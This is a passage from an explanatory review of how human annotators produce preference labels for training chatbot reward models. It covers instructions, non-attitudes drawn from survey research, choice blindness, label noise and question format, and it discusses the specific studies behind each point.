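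Coyne classifies OpenAI's annotators as mainly extending the researchers' judgement, and Anthropic's as mainly supplying evidence. Neither project was entirely consistent. OpenAI asked applicants which groups' sensitivities they could recognise, which matters more if annotators are supposed to know something the researchers don't. Anthropic valued its workers' independent judgement but made it less independent by giving them advice on Slack, though Coyne accepts that this may have been necessary in practice.

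Coyne also places Sparrow's annotators in the evidence category, since whether a chatbot has broken a rule looks like a factual question. That seems right, and the annotators' reports are evidence about what happened in the conversations. But DeepMind chose the rules, so the reports would be evidence of the annotators' values only if the annotators had some say in the rules or let their own opinions influence the reports.

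If the instructions don't make the role clear, annotators may choose different ones. An annotator checking whether an answer is "harmless" could apply company policy, the opinion of most people or their own conscience. Coyne suggests that this confusion may partly explain why annotators often agree so little. A reward model fitted to the labels would then combine answers to different questions.

The label "human values" can also make it unclear who is responsible. If a company writes the rules, hires people who agree with them and then attributes the result to the public, it appears to have let the public make decisions that the company made. Coyne calls the general problem "misattribution" and warns that it can make a company seem less responsible for harm than it is. Ouyang and colleagues avoided this by stating how much their own preferences mattered.

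Extending a company's judgement is no less legitimate than other uses of annotators. Coyne thinks companies are entitled to decide whether their chatbots sound excited or neutral, and that it is sometimes better if they clearly remain responsible for their products. For other decisions, Coyne recommends asking separate groups separate questions: people with medical knowledge for drug doses, a sample of the public for offensiveness, and a representative body for politically contested refusals. This would cost more, and someone would still have to decide how much each group's labels count in training.

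### Experiments that change the instructions

Coyne assumes that annotators respond to the wording of a task, which several experiments have tested. The clearest result comes from *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021). They distinguish descriptive annotation, which invites people to give their own opinions, from prescriptive annotation, which asks everyone to apply one standard. They randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20, and each group judged whether the same 200 Twitter posts were hateful.

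| What the group received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about "the criteria for hate speech", with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question about criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Fleiss' kappa is a counterpart of Cohen's kappa for more than two annotators. If every post divided a group in the same proportions, agreement of 73.9% would mean that about 85% of the group were on one side, and agreement of 93.7% would mean that about 97% were.

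Random assignment makes it unlikely that the group with detailed guidelines happened to have more uniform opinions. The guidelines led people who would otherwise have disagreed to give the same answer. So if annotators with detailed guidelines agree that a post is hateful, their agreement is good evidence of what the guidelines imply, but poor evidence that the annotators share a view of hatefulness.

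The short definition had no such effect. Annotators who received it agreed about as little as those who gave their personal opinions, and both groups tended to disagree about the same posts. This suggests that people fall back on their own views when instructions are brief, which is encouraging for anyone studying those views. But the experiment used only one kind of judgement and 20 people per group, and annotators labelled single posts, whereas most preference labels compare two answers.

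Asking annotators whether something breaks a rule can produce different results from asking them about the facts, even when the rule depends only on those facts. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented a dress code, a school meal policy, a policy on dogs in apartment buildings and a set of rules for online comments. Each prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. One group of MTurk workers reported which features were present without knowing the rule. Another group read the rule and judged whether the item broke it. For each policy, each group provided 20 judgements on each of 2,000 items.

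For workers who judged facts, the researchers counted an item as a violation if the worker reported any of the prohibited features. Workers who judged the rule directly found fewer violations under all four policies. The average gap was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and less than 8 points for clothing and comments.

Some of this gap could come from the scoring, because one mistakenly reported feature was enough to count as a violation. If workers mistakenly reported each absent feature 5% of the time, the chance of at least one mistake across three features would be 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. But the scoring can't be the whole explanation, because workers who judged the rule also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often. The gap also remained when the researchers gave some workers who judged facts more context, such as that the clothes were for an office or school.

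If chatbot annotators behave similarly, a developer shouldn't ask whether an answer contains dangerous information and then treat every "yes" as a vote for refusal. People may notice the information and still think that the chatbot should provide it. Balagopalan and colleagues found that models trained on factual labels predicted more violations than people found when they judged the rule directly. They studied meals, dogs, clothes and comments, so the size of the difference between factual labels and direct judgments is unknown for chatbot answers.

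Instructions can also change people's choices when everyone has the same goal. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught participants a game in which a delivery vehicle loses one point per move, gains one per coin and earns 50 for reaching its destination. Participants then compared short sections of different routes.

There are at least two sensible ways to make this comparison. Suppose one vehicle makes three moves away from its destination and collects two coins, for a total of −1 point. Another makes three moves straight towards the destination and collects no coins, for a total of −3. The first vehicle has more points so far, but it made worse decisions, because its detour loses six points in extra driving and gains only two from coins. Researchers call the points collected in a section its "partial return" and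 the points lost through poor decisions its "regret".

In one experiment, 39 participants saw the partial return of each section, another 43 saw the regret, and a control group of 42 saw neither. Nobody told participants to use these figures, but in both groups that saw one, choices moved towards the measure shown (p < 0.01). In an experiment with ten people per group, training people to calculate one of the measures also moved their choices towards it. The effect carried over to a different game for partial return but not for regret, perhaps because participants found regret tiring to calculate.

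Changing only the question had weaker effects. With nine people per group, asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" instead of which path they preferred moved choices slightly towards partial return (p < 0.05). Asking which path reflected "better decision-making" did not significantly move choices towards regret. In a version of the game that involved chance, neither of two new questions significantly moved choices in the intended direction, and one moved them towards a measure the researchers weren't targeting.

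In these experiments, the researchers taught everyone the same scoring system, so everyone had the same goal. Differences between the groups therefore came from how people turned that goal into a choice, rather than from what they wanted. Someone who treated the choices as direct evidence of goals would have wrongly concluded that the groups wanted different things.

The experiments used grid-based games with sequences of moves, and most groups were small. In language model training, annotators usually compare single answers, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say the differences between these ways of choosing largely disappear in that case. They expect their methods to matter more for long tasks that a model completes in many steps. The experiments are strong evidence that displays and training can change people's choices without changing their goals, but they don't show how much this affects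 ordinary chatbot labels.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite research in which people who believed their responses would train an AI system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it desirable norms. Such responses would misrepresent how these people act in everyday life, but could be good evidence of what they think an AI system ought to do. Whether annotators know what their labels are for can therefore change what the labels measure.

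### Why instructions can still help

Annotators still need some instructions because, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, people interpret identical questions differently. Suppose two annotators disagree about which of two answers is more harmful because one is thinking of physical injury and the other of insults. They might agree about how bad injuries and insults are, in which case a researcher would be wrong to treat their labels as a disagreement about values. A shared definition of harm would let them answer the same question.

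Instructions can explain what a word means, as when a developer says that "harmful" covers injury to the user or to other people. They can also set how much a quality should count, as OpenAI did when it told annotators to put helpfulness first. Explaining a word makes annotators' answers easier to compare and still lets them weigh harm against helpfulness themselves, while ranking the qualities replaces their weighting with the company's.

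The distinction isn't perfectly sharp, because a definition can settle a moral question. If a developer defines harm to include any criticism of a religion, an annotator who thinks such criticism is valuable has to label it harmful anyway. Researchers who want to learn what people value should therefore choose definitions that people with different values could accept. Röttger and colleagues' experiment also suggests that a brief definition may not make everyone read a question the same way.

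For many products, a company has good reason to want one standard. A social media company has to enforce the content policy it published, even if its annotators disagree with it. Röttger and colleagues argue that detailed guidelines make mistakes easier to find, because when annotators disagree, either someone misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are unclear. If annotators are giving personal opinions, a disagreement could be a mistake or a sincere difference, and the labels don't show which.

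Written guidelines also let outsiders see and challenge the standard. Readers of OpenAI's excerpts can object to its rule for weighing helpfulness against harm, which would be harder if researchers had applied the same priorities only through hiring decisions and private messages.

However, published guidelines don't show which labels depended on them. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) observes that annotators usually don't record which guidelines they used for each item, and proposes that they should. Researchers could then set aside the picks made by applying a rule and look more closely at those where no rule applied. These would be better evidence of personal standards than the full dataset, though annotators may still have guessed what the company wanted.

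A more direct approach would be to ask each annotator which answer in a pair the guidelines favour and which they would favour if the decision were theirs. An annotator who picks a different answer each time is knowingly applying a standard they don't share. One who picks the same answer both times may have agreed with the guidelines from the start, or may have absorbed them over months of work. To tell which, researchers could ask for the annotator's own preference before they have read any guidelines.

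## Answers without an opinion behind them

An annotator who tries to answer by their own standard may have no opinion and choose an answer anyway. Survey researchers have argued since the 1960s about how common such non-attitudes are, and much of that argument applies to preference labels.

### Evidence from political surveys

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse studied interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, and 10 in 20 would have done so by guessing. If people had been changing their minds, more of them should have switched sides over four years than over two, but on most questions the 1956 answers predicted the 1960 answers about as well as they predicted the 1958 answers.

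Converse concluded, in a passage that Zaller and Feldman (1992) quote, that many voters "simply do not have meaningful beliefs" even on issues that politicians have fought over for years. For a question about leaving housing and electric power to private business, the data closely fitted a model with two groups. One group never changed sides, and the other answered at random. If a share f of respondents guess, the share who take the same side twice is

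(1 − f) + f/2

A repeat rate of 13 in 20, or 65%, would mean that 70% of the people who answered were guessing.

In *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980), George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area about repealing a fictitious law, the "1975 Public Affairs Act". About a third gave an opinion, and far fewer did so when the interviewer first asked whether they had one. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser found in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981) that explicitly offering "no opinion" on real issues typically moved about a fifth of respondents into that category. Answers about the fictitious law may not have been random, since some people probably guessed from its name what it did.

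A labelling task can let participants mark two answers as about the same. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants did so in 148 of 821 judgements (18%). If they had been required to choose one answer, those judgements would have entered the dataset as preferences. Some of these ties were probably still opinions, because a person can read two answers carefully and decide that they are equally good.

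### Vague questions or missing opinions?

Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, reanalysed Converse's data to estimate how much error came from vague questions. Someone with a settled view may answer a vague question differently on different days because they read it differently. Achen attributed nearly all the inconsistency in the answers to the questions rather than the respondents. Achen also noted that Converse had needed to reword the questions for politicians, who found the simple versions hard to answer.

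The two accounts are hard to tell apart. Suppose every respondent has a real leaning and gives the matching answer 77% of the time. The repeat rate is then 0.77² + 0.23², or about 65%, the same as if 70% of people were guessing and the rest never wavered. A third interview doesn't help, because both accounts predict that 47.5% of people will take the same side all three times. With a fourth, the predictions differ only slightly, at 36% for real leanings and 39% for guessing.

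The same ambiguity affects retests of preference labels. The 68% repeat rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* would result if people picked their favoured answer 80% of the time, but also if they had firm opinions on 36% of the comparisons and chose at random on the rest. A repeat rate alone can't show how many labels have no opinion behind them.

Zaller and Feldman argued that people hold many considerations about an issue, often conflicting ones, and answer survey questions from whichever come to mind. On this view, a person has no single true attitude for the survey to measure well or badly. When Zaller and Feldman asked respondents what they were thinking about as they answered, many mentioned considerations on both sides, and these people's answers tended to be less stable.

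Suppose an annotator is judging a chatbot's refusal to take sides on a politician, and six of the ten considerations they might think of favour the refusal. If they go by the first one that comes to mind, they will approve 60% of the time. If they think of three and go with the majority, they will approve about 65% of the time. More thought makes the answer more consistent without changing what the annotator believes.

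This account fits the conflicting evidence better than the other two because it explains why answers vary and why they are still better than guesses. But Zaller later wrote that the broader theory built on it overlooks attitudes that are harder to shape, and that people may be unable to put some of these into words in a survey. An unstable answer can therefore come from someone who cares about the issue.

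### Preferences formed while answering

Psychologists reached a related conclusion by studying gambles. In *Reversals of Preference between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets such as these:

- a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

The two bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. People often took the safer bet when choosing between them, but often put a higher price on the riskier one when pricing each separately. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 people priced the riskier bet higher in every pair in which they had chosen the safer one.

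No single ranking of the bets can explain both the choice and the prices. A likely explanation is that choosing draws attention to the odds, while naming a price in dollars draws attention to the dollar amounts. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott (1979) suspected that the effect came from careless experiments, but they found it again under tighter controls and with real money. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) describes preferences like these as constructed, meaning that people form them while answering, based on what the question draws their attention to.

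A constructed preference can still be useful evidence. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and that training on it can be reasonable. They distinguish this from having no preference at all, and from choices that vary with things a model shouldn't learn, such as the order of the answers on the screen.

### Repeated ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

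Ghafouri and colleagues looked for all of these problems in two datasets. One was PRISM, whose participants scored models' answers in their own conversations. The other was *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the same 150 prompts for harm from 0 to 100. Most of the prompts were borderline by design.

Ghafouri and colleagues compared scores that the same person gave to similar prompts, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM (20%) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (36%). They also report that the median PRISM annotator gave conflicting scores on 56% of their pairs, and the median PluriHarms annotator on 37%.

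The PRISM figures overstate how unstable people were. Of the 136 conflicting pairs, 135 had the same prompt but only 65 had the same answer, and people should score good and bad answers to the same question differently. The median of 56% probably has the same problem, since PRISM participants scored several models' answers to the same opening prompt, and the median is close to the 55% found in a robustness check on about 43,900 pairs matched by prompt.

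The strictest comparison covers 44 pairs in which the prompt, the answer and the model were all identical. The scores in these pairs differed by 15 to 90 points, and by 35 on average. The researchers sorted the pairs by what they thought had gone wrong.

| Classification | Pairs | Example | One person's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
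| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 (9%) | An answer that merely repeated the user's question | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | An answer agreeing that insurrection leaders aren't good people | 63, 85 |

The 57% is a share of conflicting repeats, not of labels. The researchers left out repeats that agreed and acknowledge that they can't say how common non-attitudes are. The 25 non-attitudes would be 28% of identical repeats if PRISM contained 88 in total, and 6% if it contained 440. One person can also count more than once, since scores of 10, 50 and 100 make three conflicting pairs.

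The classification also depends on judgement. The researchers decided whether a pair was a non-attitude by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content. Under that test, they unsurprisingly put all 18 conflicts over greetings, thanks and similar exchanges in that category. But a participant might have scored a greeting 100 beside a rude reply and 10 beside a funnier one, which would be a preference that depends on context.

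Ghafouri and colleagues worry most about questions of value, but all 25 non-attitudes they found in PRISM concerned generic or factual exchanges. They classified three of the four conflicts over value-laden content as constructed preferences and the other as genuine but unsettled. These cases are good evidence that individual scores can be very noisy, but they give little reason to think that people lack opinions on contested issues.

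PluriHarms has no exact repeats, so the researchers examined seven pairs of similar prompts. They judged that three pairs meant the same thing, yet in 17% of cases the same person's ratings of the two prompts differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise a reactor's power by adjusting boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdowns. In the other four pairs, the researchers thought one prompt was clearly worse, but in 8% of cases people rated it less harmful than the other by more than 15 points.

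One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and some of those decisions are debatable. In one pair, both prompts asked how to find weaknesses in an app, but only one added "without exploiting them". Still, the average ratings were almost identical, at 48 and 49, although 22% of people rated the two prompts more than 30 points apart. If the extra words had made one prompt seem safer to most people, the averages should have differed more.

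The test also favours people who use only one end of the scale. Someone who rates everything near 100 will never rate two equivalent prompts 15 points apart, whether they are being strict or aren't reading, while a careful person who uses the whole scale has many chances to fail. The equivalent pair with the fewest large differences (5%) was about the education of Goldman Sachs executives. Both prompts averaged a rating of 6, so most people had little room to rate them differently.

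Rewording doesn't always have large effects. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), ten experienced freelancers rated examples under several paraphrases of the same instructions. Agreement stayed high, falling by only 0.07 to a kappa of 0.80. The study reworded the instructions, not the content, so it suggests that people who know what they are looking for can cope with small changes in how the instructions are worded.

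### What filtering does to majorities

Ghafouri and colleagues' most striking claim is that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The filter doesn't use repeated items. It sorts prompts into themes, such as privacy or crime, and calculates a ratio for each person and theme:

inconsistency = variance of ratings within the theme / variance expected in random sets of the person's ratings

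A ratio of 1 means a person's ratings vary as much within a theme as across prompts picked at random. Most people averaged below 1, which is evidence that their ratings had some structure. Rating everything near 100 guaranteed a low score in the 15-point test, but it doesn't here because the ratio divides by each person's own variance.

However, a high ratio doesn't necessarily mean that someone's ratings are unstable. Li and colleagues wrote prompts at 11 levels of harm, so prompts on one theme can deserve very different ratings. Someone who gives 20 to a mild question about crime and 95 to a dangerous one will have a higher ratio than someone who gives every crime prompt 100, provided their ratings elsewhere vary equally. The second person may only be stricter, and isn't more consistent in any useful sense.

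This could partly explain why people with below-median ratios rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than people with above-median ratios, and why the correlation between a person's ratio and their average rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable annotators are more permissive, but strict annotators may have low ratios simply because they put every prompt on a serious theme near the top of the scale. Ghafouri and colleagues also write in their introduction that filtering shifts average ratings by 13.2 points, but that is the gap between the two halves. Dropping one half would move the overall average by only about half as much.

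The 18.6% figure has a similar problem, because it probably combines the results of two opposite filters. In an appendix, the researchers describe simulating panels of five annotators and counting a prompt as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. Using only low-inconsistency annotators changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and using only high-inconsistency annotators changed it on 11. Together these make 28 prompts, or 18.7%.

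Verdicts on borderline prompts also flip easily. If 55% of people would call a prompt harmful by rating it above 50, a random panel of five will still reach the opposite verdict by majority vote 41% of the time. When half of the annotators are stricter than the other half, keeping only one half will change the verdict on some of these prompts. These changes show that verdicts depend on who is on the panel, but not which verdict was right. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether such filtering improves reward models.

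They also found that age, education, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in people's ratios, which varied more between themes than between people. Achen similarly found that different kinds of respondents seemed to understand Converse's questions almost equally well. In both cases, researchers would probably gain more by improving the questions than by screening out certain groups.

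### Annotators who don't notice a switched answer

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested annotators with a trick from psychology. In the original experiment, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter then secretly handed them the other photograph. Most didn't notice, and many gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

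Wu asked 50 people to compare 20 pairs of answers from Anthropic's dataset. After some choices, Wu showed them a single answer on a new page, described it as the one they had selected, and asked for their reasons. For four choices per person, this was the answer they had rejected. Participants pointed out the switch in only 18 of 200 cases (9%), and 39 of the 50 never did.

One participant had chosen an answer that explained how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. The next page showed the other answer, which said that Lucifer was a planet. The participant praised this second answer for being specific and accurate.

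This result is less damaging to preference labels than it sounds. The switch came after the choice, so in an ordinary project the developer would already have recorded the original label. Someone who doesn't notice that a friend has swapped two similar avocados may still have picked the riper one on purpose. Some participants may also have noticed the switch and said nothing, perhaps because they trusted the website more than their memory. Nine people who never objected during the task described the switch in a questionnaire afterwards.

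Suppose 90% of people with a real preference miss a switch, and 95% of people without one do. A missed switch then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, in favour of no preference, so it is almost no evidence. Nobody knows the true rates, but Wu's experiment gives no reason to think they differ much.

The written reasons are more informative. Language models classified them, and Wu's team checked the results. In 69 of the 200 cases, the reasons matched the answer the person had originally chosen, although the page was showing the other one. In 42 cases they matched the switched answer, and in 71 they were too vague to match either. The 69 cases suggest that many people had read the answers and remembered something they liked. The 42 cases are good evidence that people can invent reasons for choices they didn't make, so a developer shouldn't treat an annotator's explanation as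 proof of why they chose an answer.

Wu would have had to show participants the same pairs again later to find out whether the choices themselves were stable, and leaves this to future research. Participants agreed with Anthropic's original labels only 56% of the time, which is close to chance. This is better evidence about the stability of the choices than the missed switches are, although different tastes could also explain the low agreement.

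### What reversed labels do to a reward model

Wu also tested how many wrong labels a reward model can tolerate by training two small models on the same Anthropic dataset after randomly reversing between 0% and 50% of the labels. The average score gap between chosen and rejected answers halved with about 16% of labels reversed in one model and 33% in the other. Accuracy changed much less. In the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30%.

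The Bradley-Terry formula helps to explain the difference. Let p be the share of annotators who would choose A, and ε the chance that a label gets reversed. The share of labels that favour A is then

observed share = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

If p is 75% and ε is 10%, the observed share is 70%, and the score gap falls from 1.10 to 0.85. If ε is 30%, the share is 60% and the gap is 0.41. A still scores higher than B in both cases, and accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher. Random reversals shrink the gap without changing the order as long as ε is below 50%.

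Labeling at random does less damage than reversing the same share of labels, because a coin flip produces the "right" label half the time. Reversing 16% of labels has the same effect as replacing about a third of them with coin flips, and reversing 33% has the same effect as replacing about two-thirds. These reversals added to whatever noise Anthropic's data already contained.

Wu found that reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the closest scores did much more damage than reversing those on the 30% with the widest gaps. In the smaller model, reversing the close pairs changed the preferred answer in 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% for the wide-gap pairs. The lower repeat rate for "slightly better" choices in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggests that annotators are least consistent on close pairs. But Wu reversed every label in that group, while annotators who couldn't decide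 would get about half of them right, so the experiment shows a worst case rather than the likely effect of indecision.

When half of all labels are reversed, they contain no information about which answer people preferred. When Wu used the resulting reward model to choose the best of 64 answers, its picks were no better than random ones, although the scores it gave them kept rising as it had more answers to choose from. Its scores also had a rank correlation of 0.39 with answer length, so a reward model can end up favouring longer answers even when its labels are pure noise.

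### When people without an opinion lean one way

Random answers weaken a majority but don't reverse it. People without an opinion may instead share a habit, such as picking the answer that looks more thorough. Suppose 40% of annotators have no opinion about a pair of answers, and 40% of the rest favour the longer one. If those without an opinion pick the longer answer with probability q, its share of the labels is

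share = 0.4q + 0.6 × 0.4

If 40% of labelers have no opinion and 60% of the rest prefer the shorter of two answers, the result depends on how the people without an opinion choose. If they choose at random, the longer answer gets 44% of the labels and loses. If they pick the longer answer 70% of the time, it gets 52% and wins. The longer answer wins whenever they pick it more than 65% of the time.

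Asking the same questions twice wouldn't reliably expose annotators who favor longer answers. Someone who picks the longer answer 70% of the time will repeat 58% of their choices, not far above the 50% expected from coin flips. But someone who always picks it will repeat every choice and get a perfect score on a consistency check.

Many machine learning researchers would reply that this calls for a better model of noise, not a new theory of preferences. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, for example, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) assume that annotators first form a true preference, and that something such as distraction then reverses some of the labels. They use the same formula for reversals as above, but let ε differ between pairs. They estimate ε from how long the answers are, how predictable the text is to a language model and how far apart the scores are, and then adjust the training to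 correct for it.

Letting the error rate vary is more realistic than assuming it is the same everywhere, and it should help when tired annotators make mistakes on long or difficult pairs. But the method treats a missing opinion as a true preference that somebody recorded wrongly. Suppose 52% of the labels for a pair favour the longer answer. That fits the formula if 52% of people truly favour it and no labels are reversed. It also fits if 40% favour it and 60% of labels are reversed, since 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52. Nobody can tell from that pair's labels which explanation is right, so the method has to rely on patterns across other pairs.

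Xu and colleagues also designed the method so that ε doesn't depend on which answer won. The method can learn that mistakes are more common when one answer is much longer, but not that they favour the longer one. In the example, it could recover the majority for the shorter answer only by estimating that more than half the labels were reversed, when 40% of annotators had no preference to reverse.

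A model with a separate group for people without opinions would describe the example correctly, but it would have to estimate three unknown numbers: the size of that group, how often its members pick the longer answer, and how often everyone else does. Many combinations fit a share of 52%. For example, 20% of annotators might have no opinion and pick the longer answer 90% of the time, while 42.5% of the rest prefer it. Ghafouri and colleagues add that the right response depends on the cause. A developer should drop non-attitudes or give them less weight, interpret constructed preferences with caution, and fix a confusing task, but can't tell from a single noise term which of these is needed.

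The defenders of noise models are right that the statistical tools exist, but the tools need data that standard labelling doesn't provide. One way to get it is to change the length of the answers. Suppose a researcher pads the shorter answer, without making it better or worse, until it is the longer of the two, and shows this version to half the annotators. In the example, the habit of picking the longer answer now favours the padded one. The answer that was originally longer gets 52% from annotators who see the original pair and 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.24, or 36%, from those who see the padded version. The average is 44%, the same as if the annotators without an opinion had flipped coins, so the originally shorter answer wins again.

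The 16-point gap between the two halves shows that length affected the choices, but not whether the people it affected had no opinion or a weak one that length could outweigh. Repeated items and an "unsure" button would help distinguish the two. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 others in between, and estimate that 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project. For *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a dataset about how robots should behave, every participant answered the same 20 scenarios twice so the researchers could separate differences in taste from careless answers.

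Repeated questions are better evidence about a dataset than about any one annotator. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 per annotator, but with 15, about 15% of annotators who chose by coin flip would give the same answer again on ten or more. About a third of annotators with a true repeat rate of 68% would do so on fewer than ten. A developer who excluded everyone below ten would remove many annotators with real but weak preferences and keep some who had none.

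Researchers can also watch how people read. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that annotators who went back and forth between two answers at least twice were more likely to disagree with others, while rereading was more common among those who agreed. Going back and forth may be a sign of indecision, but it could also mean the annotator is weighing two things they care about.

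## Question format, time and pay

An annotator can have a clear opinion about two answers and still give a label that doesn't match it. The question may confuse them, none of the options may fit, or they may run out of time to read. Survey researchers have long studied how people turn opinions into survey responses, and their work helps predict where labelling goes wrong.

### Four steps to an answer

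In *The Psychology of Survey Response* (2000), Roger Tourangeau, Lance Rips and Kenneth Rasinski divided answering a survey question into four steps. Respondents work out what the question means, recall relevant information, form a judgement and fit it to the available options.

An annotator comparing two long answers about whether to repay a student loan early might take "better" to mean "better written", forget a warning in the first answer while reading the second, or let one alarming sentence outweigh everything else. If they judge the answers equally good, the interface may still require them to pick one.

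In an experiment in *Activating the Annotator* (2026), 60 people completed an extra step before labelling, meant to bring their own experience to mind, while 44 others labelled the same items without it. The first group gave higher average harm ratings (3.12 against 2.78, p = 0.029), and its ratings of each item varied more. The extra step may have helped people apply their own standards, or led them to think the researchers were interested in harm.

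The psychologist Jon Krosnick argued in 1991 that many respondents take shortcuts through the four steps, which he called satisficing. The economist Herbert Simon had used the term for settling on an option that is good enough. In the mild form, people hurry through every step and accept the first reasonable answer. In the strong form, they skip recall and judgement and choose something that looks defensible. Krosnick expected more satisficing when questions are hard and when respondents are less able to answer them or have little motivation.

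Labelling often combines these conditions. An annotator may have to compare two 500-word answers about tax law, know little about the subject and earn the same whichever one they pick. If annotators satisfice, we should expect them to favour answers that look thorough, repeat the same choices late in a long session and avoid choices that create extra work for them.

*Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which people gave incorrect answers to make a survey less of a burden. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) applies this idea to annotators, predicting that they will correct fewer of an AI system's suggested labels if each correction takes more effort. Some rating tasks create this incentive by accident. In *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (2023), raters who gave an answer one of the two lowest scores also had to point out specific problems,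 which gave tired raters a reason to score higher. But raters took slightly longer to choose "I don't know" than to choose the middle score, which suggests that they didn't use that option to save time.

### Ratings against comparisons

Developers can ask annotators to score answers one at a time or to compare them. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), an early test of whether this choice matters, collected both kinds of label for 500 pairs of answers from a small language model. Thirteen MTurk workers scored single answers from 1 to 7, and another 13 compared pairs and could call the two answers equal. The researchers combined three workers' labels for each item, then checked whether the scores ranked each pair the same way as the direct comparison.

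| Result for the pair | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Scores and comparison agreed | 40.6% |
| One gave a tie and the other picked a side | 45.0% |
| They picked opposite sides | 14.2% |

Bansal and colleagues report that the two formats disagreed on about 60% of comparisons. Most of these disagreements involved a tie in one format, which is a milder conflict than a reversal. When both formats showed a preference, the preferences were opposite 34% of the time.

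Different people gave the scores and the comparisons, so some of the disagreement would have occurred without any change of format. The researchers also measured agreement among people who all compared pairs, giving half credit if only one side called a tie. A fourth worker agreed with the other three at a rate of 62.7%. Scoring the table the same way gives 40.6 + 45.0/2, or 63.1%, so the two formats agreed about as well as one worker agreed with three others using the same format. This doesn't show that format made no difference, because two groups of three should agree more often than one person and a group, but the format effect is clearly not as large as 60%.

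GPT-3.5-Turbo also labeled 42,000 pairs in both formats, so differences between people could not affect the results. Its scores and comparisons disagreed 58% of the time but gave opposite preferences for only 9% of pairs. Format alone can therefore change labels, at least for a language model.

Question format also affected which training method looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores from GPT-3.5-Turbo and another on its comparisons, then used each to choose the best of 64 answers. When people compared the chosen answers with those from an older OpenAI model, the comparison-trained model raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the score-trained model raised it by 5.3. When people scored the answers instead, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points, respectively. The evaluation used too few prompts (553) to show which method was better under scoring, but the comparison-trained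 model no longer had a clear lead.

Newer studies also find that ties cause much of the apparent disagreement. For *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people compared 120 pairs of answers, and the researchers excluded one person who agreed less with the others. Among the remaining five, 63% of disagreements were between someone who called a tie and someone who preferred one answer. When two people both chose a preferred answer, they agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.68.

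A developer can hide these disagreements by removing the tie option. *JudgmentBench* (2026), a project on legal work, told evaluators to go with their slight preference between equivalent answers "even if it feels like a coin toss". Forced choices may also save a little time. In *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* (2021), people who had already read two documents judged them faster when they couldn't declare a tie.

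Scores are hard to compare because people use scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), annotators judged aesthetic quality on a five-point scale and in pairs. One annotator's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65, and the share of scores at the two ends of the scale ranged from 10% to 81% across annotators. A 3 may therefore be a high score for the first annotator and a low one for the second. Annotators' rankings were closer to the group's when they compared pairs (correlations of 0.78 to 0.92) than when they gave scores (0.71 to 0.87).

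That is an argument for using comparisons to rank answers. However, *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) notes that studies of one format often don't test it adequately against the other. Comparisons also don't record whether either answer was acceptable. If both of a chatbot's answers insult the user, for example, the label shows only which one the annotator preferred.

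### Screens, order and tiredness

In an experiment on task layout, Kern and colleagues randomly assigned 917 people to five versions of an annotation task about hate speech and offensive language. All five versions used the same 3,000 tweets and the same definitions.

| Version | Marked as hate speech | Marked as offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
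| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
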